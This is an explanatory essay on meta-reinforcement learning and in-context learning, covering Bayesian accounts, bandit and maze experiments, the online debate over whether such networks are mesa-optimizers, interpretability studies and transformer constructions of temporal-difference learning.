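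A small example shows why such a policy explores. An agent has two pulls left. It knows that the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.55. It has never tried the right arm, whose probability of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that arm's expected payoff is 0.5. Pulling left twice gives 1.10 on average. If the agent pulls right first, that pull gives 0.5 on average. Half the time the right arm pays, so the agent raises its estimate to 2/3 and pulls right again. Otherwise it goes back to the left arm and expects 0.55. The second pull is then worth about 0.608 on average, for a total of 1.108. Trying the right arm first is therefore slightly better, though with only one pull left the agent should choose left.

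This theory is behind Shah's remark that an agent will unsurprisingly explore and then exploit. When the task is hidden, maximizing reward leads the agent to explore.

### What the proof takes for granted

The first assumption is that training gave some weight to the true task. Ortega and colleagues call this the realizable case. A predictor trained only on coins with a fixed bias, for example, might receive a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. It counts about as many heads as tails, so it keeps forecasting heads with probability near 0.5 and never learns the pattern. The mixture is still right for the tasks in training, but this sequence comes from outside them, and its pattern lies in the order of the flips, which the counts discard.

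The second assumption is that training reaches the best predictor. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". The network must be able to represent the solution and hold the necessary statistics in its memory, and gradient descent must find the right weights from a finite number of samples. Tasks are easier when their histories have simple summaries. If no summary exists, the number of histories the network must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

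Because of these assumptions, much still has to be tested by experiment. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the account on prediction and bandit tasks and found that trained agents behave much like Bayes-optimal ones. The proof also assumes a supply of separate tasks, though Ortega and colleagues argue that a single long stream of data can sometimes replace it.

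### The replies to Shah

The post's author objected that the researchers had been surprised by their own result, and thought it implausible that they lacked basic knowledge of reinforcement learning. Most were neuroscientists by training, but a few had computer science degrees and all but one had already co-authored machine learning papers. The author added that Duan and colleagues, who clearly knew the field, had also described their trained agent as a learning algorithm.

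Shah conceded that the surprise was evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to reinforcement learning researchers. He added that the 2018 paper was aimed at neuroscientists, who might well find it surprising, and that Duan and colleagues didn't claim to be surprised. Others in machine learning also seem to have missed the connection. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), an anonymous reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues called the Bayesian account a "very simple (but important) idea" and thought that the meta-learning community had mostly ignored it.

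I don't think the researchers' surprise damages the theory, since a consequence can follow from a theorem without anyone having noticed it.

It bears more on the second step in Shah's argument, the expectation that training will find a near-optimal policy. In 2016 that was less certain than the form of the optimal policy, and an experiment was the way to test it.

There was less disagreement about wording than the tone of the thread suggests. Shah wrote that it is reasonable to describe the network both as "conditioning on observations" and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm. He also agreed that the learning takes place in the activations. He objected that readers treated a predictable result as important news. Ortega and colleagues also use both descriptions, and conclude that a slow learning system can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure". Wang and Botvinick later co-wrote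 *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which sets out a research program for psychology. It starts from the finding that meta-learning can construct "Bayes-optimal learning algorithms", a phrase that combines the two descriptions.

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, agreed with Shah about the evidence. He had upvoted the post, but he thought the result was neither new nor informative about the internal structure of models. The post's author had trouble reconciling this with Hubinger's own paper, which had called the experiments the closest thing yet to a mesa-optimizer, but that description doesn't mean the experiments had produced one. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, had already suggested a simple rule that could solve the image task: usually pick the image that has recently given the most reward, and occasionally pick one at random.

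The Bayesian derivation has the same limitation. It determines which forecast or action is best after each history, but not how a network computes it. A network could update explicit probabilities for each task, keep a pair of counts, or store something close to a lookup table for short sequences, and all three could produce identical outputs. So neither the proof nor the experiments show whether the network contains a search.

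The post's author answered that it was hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' maze agent could find its target quickly without doing something that deserves to be called search. Shah replied that if "search" is defined broadly enough to cover that, then any generally intelligent policy trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make this more likely. If the definition is narrower, Shah argued, someone has to look inside the network to tell whether it searches.

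A user called Vaniver drew a more practical distinction between a model that locates its current task among those it already knows and a model that learns a new one. A system that developers consider safe because it lacks some ability might acquire that ability later if it can learn in deployment. Vaniver conceded that there is no sharp line between the two cases, and that restricting a system to tasks it already knows may not help much if its developers misjudge how far its knowledge generalizes.

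In the Bayesian account, the difference is one of degree and depends on how broad the prior is. Ortega and colleagues consider an extreme case where the "tasks" are all possible computer programs, and a program of $l$ bits has prior probability $2^{-l}$. By the bound above, a predictor with this prior would lose at most 1,000 bits in total on any sequence that a 1,000-bit program generates, so it would eventually learn to predict any computable pattern. It would do this only by inferring from its history, though no computer can calculate the mixture exactly.

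## What trained agents did on bandit and control tasks

The Bayesian argument identifies the best response to each history but doesn't show how close training gets to it. Bandits are a good test of this because statisticians worked out strong strategies for them decades before anyone trained a network to play. Wang and colleagues compared their small, 48-unit LSTM network with three of these strategies.

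One was Thompson sampling. Another was UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, the score of arm $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat\mu_i+c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $c$ is a constant that the experimenter tunes. Suppose that after 20 pulls one arm has averaged 0.6 over 16 pulls and the other has averaged 0.4 over 4 pulls. With $c=1$ the scores are 1.21 and 1.62, so UCB tries the neglected arm. With $c=0.2$ they are 0.72 and 0.64, and it stays with the arm that has paid better.

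The Gittins index also scores each arm separately. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per pull that would be as attractive as the chance to play the arm for as long as it looks worthwhile. An arm with few pulls therefore has a higher index than an arm that has been pulled many times and has the same expected reward. If play never ends and later rewards count for less, always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal.

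On bandits with two independent arms, the trained network had lower regret over 100 pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than the Gittins strategy. It played at chance level without the reward input, so its performance depended on the payoffs in the context.

Beating Thompson sampling and UCB is less impressive than it sounds. Duan and colleagues point out that most published bandit algorithms aim for low regret in the long run, which leaves some room to beat them in a short game. Wang's network trained only on games of 100 pulls and was given the number of the current pull, so it could learn when exploring stops being worthwhile. It didn't match the Gittins index, which is a harder standard.

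The plotted results also come from the best runs. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count). They picked the five best networks on 150 of the test bandits and plotted their average on the other 150. Using separate bandits for selection and plotting keeps luck on particular bandits from inflating the results. The experiment is evidence that training can find a good bandit strategy, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary run would have done.

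### Paying for information

With independent arms, an agent can do well while always pulling an arm that might be the best. Wang and colleagues designed another bandit in which such an agent does badly. It has eleven arms, each with a fixed payoff, and the agent gets five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payoff of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. The target changes from episode to episode, but the eleventh arm's payoff always identifies it.

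An agent that starts with the eleventh arm gets 0.55 on average from the first pull. It then knows the target and collects 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of

$$0.55+4\times5=20.55.$$

The alternative is to try the first ten arms in turn and stay with the target once it turns up. If the target is the first arm tried, the total is 25. If it is the second, the agent gets 1 and then four payoffs of 5, or 21 in all, and each further miss costs another 4. There is a one in ten chance of finding the target on any particular pull, and in half of all episodes the agent doesn't find it and gets 5. The average is

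$$\tfrac{1}{10}(25+21+17+13+9)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times5=11.$$

On the first pull alone, searching looks better, since an untried arm pays 1.4 on average and the eleventh pays 0.55. Training also gave each reward only 80% of the weight of the one before it, which makes waiting less attractive. Even so, pulling the informative arm first earns a discounted total of about 12.4, compared with 6.8 for searching. The trained network learned this strategy, pulling the eleventh arm once and the target for the rest of the episode.

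Thompson sampling can't find it, even if it starts with the correct prior. The eleventh arm is not the best arm in any version of the task, so its probability of being best is zero and Thompson sampling never pulls it. It searches the other arms and averages 11. UCB does worse because it tries every arm once before it repeats any, and five pulls aren't enough to try all eleven.

This task showed that reward training can lead a network to accept a guaranteed loss now for a larger gain later, which the independent-arm bandits couldn't show. But much of the solution could be stored in the weights. The informative arm is always in the same place, so the network can learn during training to pull it first, and after that it only has to match ten possible payoffs to ten arms. Nobody tested whether it would find an informative arm in a new position.

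### Behavior that looks like planning

In a bandit, the agent learns about an arm by pulling it. In the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to study planning in people, an action's result depends on which state it happens to lead to. Each round starts in the same state, where the agent can go left or right. Left leads to state A with probability 0.75 and otherwise to state B. Right leads to B with probability 0.75 and otherwise to A. One of these two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Wang and colleagues chose the better state at random for each episode of ten rounds. If A is better, going left gives a reward 70% of the time ($0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1$) and going right 30% of the time.

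Model-free and model-based learners respond differently when an unlikely transition is followed by a reward. Suppose the agent goes right, ends up in A against the odds, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which keeps a running value for each action, credits "right" and goes right again. A model-based learner, which uses its knowledge of where actions lead, credits A and goes left next time, because left is more likely to lead there. The trained network behaved like the model-based learner, although the algorithm that trained its weights was model-free.

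The doubt about whether the network was planning comes from work by Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), which Wang and colleagues cite. A network could do without planning here because the transition probabilities were the same in every episode. Training could therefore store in the weights a rule to choose "left" when A is the good state and "right" when B is. The network would then have to remember only which state is good. A reward in A or a failure in B suggests that A is, and the other two outcomes suggest B. After a single round, this method identifies the better state 90% of the time. An agent can use it to pass the standard test for planning without ever comparing two possible futures.

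If the transition probabilities had also changed from episode to episode, no fixed rule of this kind would have been enough, and the network would have had to learn where its actions led. Wang and colleagues thought more varied training could produce something closer to real planning. They mention recurrent networks trained on random mazes in 2007, which approximated dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from a goal to find the value of each position.

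### One look at an unfamiliar image

Wang's bandits have the same two or eleven arms in every episode, but the image task tests whether a network can associate a payoff with something it has never seen. Fewer than half of the runs reached the top score on it. Wang and colleagues borrowed the task from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who gave a version of it to monkeys in the 1940s. He showed a monkey two objects, one of which covered food. He kept the same two objects for several rounds, swapping their left and right positions at random, and then replaced both with new ones. After much practice, the monkeys guessed on the first round with each new pair and chose correctly from then on.

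In the computer version, the network saw a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. After it held its view on a central cross, two photographs appeared, one on each side, and it chose one by turning towards it. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1 throughout the ten-round episode. The first choice is a guess that earns zero on average, so a perfect player averages 9 points per episode from the photographs. Wang and colleagues drew the test photographs from 1,000 that they had kept out of training.

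The successful networks behaved like Harlow's monkeys. From the second round they always chose the rewarded photograph, whether or not their first guess had been right. They couldn't have done this by repeating a movement, because the photographs changed sides, and their weights couldn't contain the answer, because they had never seen those photographs before. Wang and colleagues report that the same kind of network also solved a harder version, in which one recurring photograph was paired with a new one each time and was the right choice in only some episodes.

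The agent can learn from one example because it already learned in training that there are two roles, that they stay fixed for the whole episode, and that position doesn't matter. The first outcome supplies the one bit of information it still lacks.

### Longer games, small random worlds and mazes

Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. They drew each arm's reward probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits. The table shows six of their nine settings.

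| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

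The network sometimes scores slightly higher than Gittins. This is possible because Gittins is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal only for endless play with discounting, whereas these games have a fixed length. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the indices. In short games the network matches or beats every other strategy tested. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, its improvement over random play is only 88% of Gittins's.

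To find the cause of the shortfall, Duan and colleagues trained the same network design to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy. The imitator scored as well as Gittins on new bandits, so the network could run a strategy that good, but reinforcement learning had failed to find the weights for it. This result bears on the weakest step in Rohin Shah's argument, the expectation that reinforcement learning will end up near the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning did so in easy settings but fell short in the hardest.

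Their next test used small worlds with ten states and five actions. They drew each world's average rewards and transition probabilities at random, and an episode lasted ten steps. To learn such a world completely, an agent would have to estimate 50 average rewards and 50 sets of transition probabilities, but ten episodes provide only 100 steps. With ten episodes, the network earned 156.2 on average, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm and 100.1 for random play. At 50 episodes it was still narrowly ahead, but at 100 it had fallen behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

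Duan and colleagues think the early advantage comes from exploiting sooner. When there is too little time to learn the whole environment, settling for a decent strategy is better than continuing to explore, and training on short trials rewards that. They attribute the later disadvantage to training, which gets harder as trials get longer.

The maze task added vision. The agent saw only images from inside the maze and had to search for a target using low-level steps and turns. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 others. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second run was as short as the first or shorter in 91.7% of mazes. In mazes nearly twice as wide, a size not seen in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps,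 and the second run was as short or shorter in 71.4% of mazes.

The maze results have several weak points. The agent had learned to use the first episode in the second, as training required, but when Duan and colleagues gave it three more episodes in the small mazes, it slowed slightly, to about 43 steps. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and started searching again. These numbers also come from the best of several runs, which differed greatly depending on their random initial weights. Still, the maze is the only one of the 2016 experiments described here in which a network had to explore a space over dozens of steps and use what it found in another attempt.

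### Robots with hidden physics, and the Adaptive Agent

Robot engineers arrived at a similar training setup for practical reasons. Training a controller in simulation is much cheaper than training it on a real robot, but no simulation gets the friction, weights and motor strengths exactly right. Engineers therefore often draw these values at random for each simulated episode, so that the controller can cope with a range of physical conditions that they hope includes the real ones.

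Randomized physics is a hidden task for the controller. If a robot pushes a block with a force of 2 newtons on a nearly frictionless table and the block accelerates by 1 meter per second squared, its mass must be about 2 kilograms. A controller with memory can use that on its next push, but one without memory has to choose the same compromise force for every possible block. OpenAI trained a recurrent network on randomized physics to control its 2019 robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube, and reported signs that the controller adapted during an episode.

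Training can produce an in-context learner even if nobody intends it to. Engineers want a controller that still works when moved from simulation to a real machine, and a network with memory achieves this partly by identifying which machine it is controlling.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, applied the approach of the 2016 papers at a much larger scale. It used a transformer with a long memory and was trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. DeepMind reported that it adapted to unfamiliar tasks in that world about as quickly as people did. Hoppmann and Scholz, whose survey traces a path from the early meta-learners to this agent, highlight two techniques in its training. In distillation, a new network learns to copy an earlier one before training continues. An automatic curriculum picks the agent's training tasks as it improves. The bandit experiments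 needed neither technique. The Adaptive Agent widens the evidence in the dispute over what such networks are, because an agent in a new three-dimensional game may have to discover the goal and the rules, which is more than the single unknown fact in a two-armed bandit.

### Training on learning histories and on optimal actions

Duan's imitation experiment suggested another way to produce an in-context learner. If reward training has trouble finding a good strategy that the network could run, a developer can train the network to copy good behavior instead. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 generalized this idea, and most larger systems since have built on one of them.

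Algorithm distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, goes as follows.

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks, and record everything it does, from its clumsy first episodes to its skilled last ones.
2. Train a transformer to predict the next action in these records from a history that spans several episodes.
3. Freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context, where its own actions and rewards build up the history.

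In the records, later actions tend to be better than earlier ones. A transformer that predicts these actions well has to predict the improvement, so it should also improve when it acts on its own predictions in a new task. The context must be long enough to show the improvement, which makes the method computationally demanding. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) reduces the computation by repeatedly compressing the older history into a memory of fixed size. The compressed version generally matched or beat the original with much shorter contexts, which suggests that most of a learning history is redundant.

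The decision-pretrained transformer, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2023, is trained to predict the best action in a new situation, given that situation and a set of past steps from the same task. This is the imitation case that Ortega and colleagues had analyzed, so the ideal result is a form of Thompson sampling. The developer doesn't need learning histories or an expert for the new tasks the model will face, but does need a good expert for every training task.

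Laskin's and Lee's methods are better evidence about how far in-context learning can be scaled than about when it arises by itself. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue that when a network behaves like a known learning algorithm, this is less surprising if it has learned to match that algorithm and more interesting if training only rewarded good actions.

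*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of the recent systems that copy optimal actions, a transformer with 928 million parameters. It was trained on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten areas, including robot arms, two-handed manipulation, simulated driving, and heating and cooling in buildings. Polubarov and colleagues kept another 46 tasks from the same areas for testing and scored each test on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches the expert that supplied the training actions.

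With 2,500 steps of expert behavior as context, the model scored 102 on new driving tasks, 100 on a set of control problems, 92 on building climate and 78 on city energy management. It did 4% better than the group's earlier model on simulated bodies with altered physical parameters, which was the closest of these tests to randomized physics. These tests measure imitation in context, since the model can copy the expert's behavior. Polubarov and colleagues also started the model with an empty context, so it had to rely on its own experience. It did about as well as with the expert's steps in eight of the ten areas, but worse on the new robot-arm tasks and on two-handed manipulation.

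That result may mean that the model quickly learns from its own actions what a new task requires, or that the new tasks are close enough to the training tasks that it has little to learn. In another test, Polubarov and colleagues increased the expert context from 500 to 4,000 steps. Scores rose in three areas and stayed about the same in the other seven, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. On the training tasks, the model was close to the expert's level from the first episode in four areas, so it had little left to learn there either.

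Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose testing such cases by showing the model the same situation with two different contexts and checking whether its action changes in the way the better evidence calls for. They consider average reward on new tasks insufficient because a model can score well while ignoring its context. Polubarov and colleagues ran half of this test. They held a situation fixed and let the context grow from nothing to 500 steps, and the model's sampled actions went from widely spread to tightly clustered, as one would expect of Thompson sampling. Run and Ding would also want to see that the new actions earned more.

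The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from robot-arm tasks that the model had trained on, but with the goal in a new position. Without demonstrations, it reached 85% of the expert's score. That was 3% more than REGENT, an earlier system that looks up similar situations in expert records and had 100 expert episodes to use. Polubarov and colleagues still conclude that the model is better at exploiting what it has learned than at exploring. It also can't move to an entirely new area, because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers.

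The newest result for robots that work from camera images and language is *VLRLA* (2026). The model learned from the histories produced by fine-tuning an existing robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on six manipulation tasks. Its success rate on those tasks was on average 17.6 percentage points higher than that of $\pi_{0.5}$, and it also beat a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. It improved on $\pi_{0.5}$ in all six new tasks as well, but the average gain was 7.3 points, less than half as large. A rival model that received no reward information did worse on three of the new tasks and matched it on the other three, where there is no sign that seeing rewards helped.

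Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained transformers with preferences, meaning judgments about which of two options is better, instead of numerical rewards. They report results comparable to those of reward-trained models on navigation, continuous control, and bandits in which the agent is told only which of two arms did better.

### Language models that practice across attempts

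Researchers have since applied reward training to language models as well. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3, an openly available language model, on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Like Duan's maze agent, the model got several attempts at the same instance, in this case three, and kept the record of earlier attempts in its context. Its reward was the number of successful attempts. The test used two other games, maze navigation and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence.

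The most useful part of the design is the comparison model, a second copy that Lin and colleagues trained on the same five games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each attempt by itself. Only the first copy was rewarded for learning things on one attempt that helped on the next. The table gives third-attempt success rates for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| Test game | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained across three attempts |
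|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training helped in the maze but slightly hurt performance in Mastermind. Training across attempts helped in both, and the model kept improving from one attempt to the next, while the comparison model leveled off or got worse. The 2016 experiments all trained networks on varied tasks and on the use of history at the same time, so their results don't show which mattered. Here both models trained on equally varied tasks, and the larger gains came only when the reward covered several attempts.

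The two trained models differed less in exploration than in success. After failing its first attempt at a maze, the model trained across attempts visited an average of 4.69 new positions in its second, compared with 4.11 for the comparison model and 1.64 for the untrained one. Most of the extra exploration came with ordinary reward training. The rest of the advantage may come from making better use of what the model had already found.

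The test games were new to this training, but Qwen3 had already learned from enormous amounts of text, which must have included explanations of Mastermind. It therefore didn't have to discover the rules or what a good guess looks like. It still had to find the hidden sequence and use its six earlier guesses when it made its last three. Two test games are also a small sample, and context length limited Lin and colleagues to three attempts.

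Lin and colleagues repeated the training with smaller and larger versions of Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these two games. To compare the sizes, they used each model from the point in training where it did best on the third attempt at the test games. This inflates the results, much as picking five runs out of 100 does, and here they had no separate set of tests to check the choice. The advantage of larger models was greatest on the third attempt and smallest on the first, where the largest sometimes did worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues think the larger models may use the first attempt to gather information, as Wang's network did when it pulled the arm with the smallest reward.

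## What the trained networks compute, and whether they pursue a goal

To learn how a network computes its choices, researchers have to examine its activations or prove something about its weights, because the choices alone don't reveal it.

### Comparing two machines state by state

Vladimir Mikulik, who had co-written the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, and colleagues compared the internal workings of trained networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They treated both as state machines, in which each input changes the state, and the state and input together determine the output. The ideal coin predictor's state is its counts of heads and tails, so another head changes it from 3 heads and 2 tails to 4 heads and 2 tails. A recurrent network's state is the set of numbers in its memory.

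Simulation is a test borrowed from theoretical computer science. A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ assigns a state of $M$ to every state of $N$ and meets two conditions.

- If an input takes $N$ from state $s$ to state $s'$, the same input takes $M$ from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$.
- For every input, $N$ in state $s$ gives the same output as $M$ in state $\phi(s)$.

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other, but one can simulate the other without the reverse being true. Suppose a network remembers the order of coin tosses as well as the counts. It is in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the ideal predictor is in the same state, "2 heads, 1 tail", after both. A map from the network to the ideal predictor can send both network states to that one state. A map in the other direction can send that state to only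 one of the two network states, which will be wrong for the other sequence.

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks, each 20 steps long, for which they could calculate the ideal behavior. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network forecast coin tosses, draws from several categories, or numbers from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits, for which they calculated the ideal behavior using Gittins indices. For each task they trained ten LSTM networks, with layers of 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

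Mikulik and colleagues first compared behavior. In the prediction tasks, they gave the trained network and the ideal agent the same observations and added up the differences between their forecasts. In the bandits, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be equally good. On the first pull of a symmetric bandit, for example, either arm will do. Over 500 test episodes, the trained networks were practically indistinguishable from the ideal agents. In the episodes they plotted, the match held for 30 steps, ten more than in training.

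The ten networks trained on the same task behaved differently early in training and then converged on the ideal behavior. This supports Rohin Shah's expectation that training finds a near-optimal policy, at least for tasks with two arms and 20 pulls. But Duan and colleagues' networks fell well short of the Gittins strategy on tasks with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

### What the state comparison can and cannot establish

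Exact simulation is too strict a test for networks, whose states are long lists of real numbers, so Mikulik and colleagues looked for approximate maps. They compressed each network's memory to as many dimensions as the ideal agent's state has, keeping the directions in which the memory varied most. Then they trained small networks to act as the map $\phi$, one from the trained network to the ideal agent and one in reverse, and scored each in two ways.

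The state score measures how far the mapped states fall from the real ones. The output score measures how much the output changes when the mapped state is run through the other machine in place of the original. For the bandits, the trained network played and the ideal agent was fed the same actions and rewards, so that both machines had the same history.

The state scores were good in almost every task, though somewhat worse in the bandit tasks. The output scores were good when the map went from the network to the ideal agent, but sometimes poor in the reverse direction. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses, because training doesn't reward a minimal memory.

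Mikulik and colleagues themselves report a serious weakness in the state scores, which were often no better for trained networks than for untrained ones with random weights. The likely reason is a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to send every different history to a different point in its memory, so another program can still read the whole history. After three tosses, the eight possible histories are at eight different points. The map can learn that three of these points correspond to two heads and one tail, but then the map has done the counting rather than the network.

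A good state score therefore means that the information is available in the memory, but not necessarily that the network's computation is organized around that information.

The output score from the network to the ideal agent is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems. If the map can recover the counts even from an untrained network, and the trained network's forecasts match the ideal ones, a good output score follows almost automatically. The reverse direction is a harder test because the counts alone must put the network into a state from which it responds correctly, and there the match partly failed. Plots of the trained networks' states did resemble those of the ideal agents, while plots for untrained networks did not, but the case for a shared computation is still much weaker than the case for shared behavior.

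Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether a network searches, because the simulation test compares machines' states and outputs after each input, not how they compute an output from a state. One bandit agent could look up a stored index for its current counts, while another could work through possible future pulls before every choice. Both would pass the test if they kept the same counts and made the same choices, but only the second would be searching as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer.

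Mikulik and colleagues also caution that on more complex tasks, a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not reach it.

### Recurrent agents studied through their choices

Safa Alver and Doina Precup, in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the hidden state acts as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible task given what the agent has seen. To test this, they trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after every episode, but they told it which task it was in from the second episode on. They reasoned that if this agent did as well as an ordinary recurrent agent, the ordinary agent must be carrying a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

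The experiments used two tiny environments. One was a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing, and the agents had ten pulls. The other was a corridor with the goal at the left or right end, and the agents had two episodes to find it. The two agents performed about equally well in both environments, and each averaged 9.5 out of 10 in the bandit.

But 9.5 is also the best that any agent can average there. The first pull is a guess worth 0.5, and the other nine can each earn 1. Any recurrent agent that masters this bandit will match the agent that knows the answer, whatever form its memory takes. The experiment shows that one bit of information about the task is enough to reach this score, but Alver and Precup didn't check whether the activations contain only that bit.

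Alver and Precup's account is more useful for explaining failures. A recurrent agent trained only to make a simulated ant run forwards could not make it run backwards, and they argue that the agent's memory had never learned to recognize "backwards" as a possible task. They similarly argue that agents do poorly when rewards are rare because an agent that receives no reward has nothing to infer the task from. These failures fit the inference view well, but we would also expect them from a second learner with narrow built-in biases.

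In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits with ten pulls. They penalized the weights for moving away from a simple default, which limited how much information the weights could hold. Stronger penalties made the networks learn simpler rules.

To identify the rules, Binz and Endres fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from three quantities:

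- the difference between the two arms' estimated payoffs
- the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, which matters to UCB
- the payoff difference divided by the total uncertainty, which matters to Thompson sampling

The most tightly restricted networks mostly picked the arm with the higher estimated payoff. As Binz and Endres relaxed the penalty, regret fell and the networks' choices gradually became more like those of an unrestricted network. Strategies varied across the networks much as they did among 44 people who had played the same kind of bandit task. For 42 of those people, the restricted networks explained the choices much better than a rule that only compares estimated payoffs.

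Like Alver and Precup, Binz and Endres studied the networks' choices rather than their hidden states. Their result still complicates the Bayesian account, in which each history has one best response. A network with limited capacity may learn a cruder strategy, and two networks trained on the same bandits may learn different strategies.

### A learning rule written in attention weights

For transformers, researchers can write down weights that carry out a known learning algorithm. Most of this work concerns temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much future reward an agent can expect from each state.

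The method compares the estimate for a state with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate for the current state is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, the estimate for the next state is 4, and the discount factor is 0.5. The reward and the discounted estimate add up to $1+0.5\times4=3$, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.2, the method raises the estimate from 2 to 2.2.

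When there are many states, an algorithm describes each one by a list of features $x$ and estimates its value as the product $x^\top w$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable numbers. For step $j$ of a record with $n$ steps, the error is

$$\delta_j=r_{j+1}+\gamma\,x_{j+1}^\top w-x_j^\top w,$$

where $r_{j+1}$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The algorithm then changes $w$ to

$$w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}\delta_j\,x_j,$$

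where $\alpha$ is the step size.

A single attention layer with suitable weights can do exactly this. Attention scores each item in the context by how it relates to the item being processed, then adds up the items' contents in proportion to their scores. Xie and colleagues put the features $x_j$, the discounted next features $\gamma x_{j+1}$ and the reward $r_{j+1}$ in one column for each step. A final column contains the number 1 and the current $w$.

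1. The layer compares the final column with the column for step $j$. It multiplies the reward by 1 and the two sets of features by $w$, with a minus sign for the current state. The score comes out as $\delta_j$.
2. From the same column, the layer reads out the content $\alpha x_j$.
3. The layer multiplies each content by its score, averages over the steps and adds the result to $w$.

The $w$ in this calculation is a list of numbers in the context, not one of the transformer's weights, so it can change while those weights stay frozen.

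One pass through the layer makes one update. Xie and colleagues let the model write out the new $w$, add it to the context and run again, which is a very simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. They proved that the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it levels off. The remaining error falls roughly in proportion to the amount of experience in the context, so more reasoning steps can't make up for missing data. Jiuqi Wang and others had shown in 2025 that a transformer with many layers can make one such update per layer, without writing anything out.

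These results cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the construction to two algorithms that also improve the policy. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state, so an agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate acts better as its estimates improve. Actor-critic keeps one list of numbers for the value estimates and another for the policy. One attention layer can compute the whole update for either algorithm.

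The layer only outputs a new $w$. An ordinary program outside the transformer uses $w$ to choose actions and collect the next 20 steps of experience. For actor-critic, the context also includes a precomputed quantity that gives the direction in which to shift the policy. When Liang and Lai replaced this quantity with the raw features, the transformer could no longer learn the exact policy update.

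### Whether training finds the rule

A construction of this kind proves that the architecture can express a learning algorithm. The same architecture can express many other functions, so the proof does not show whether training would produce that algorithm.

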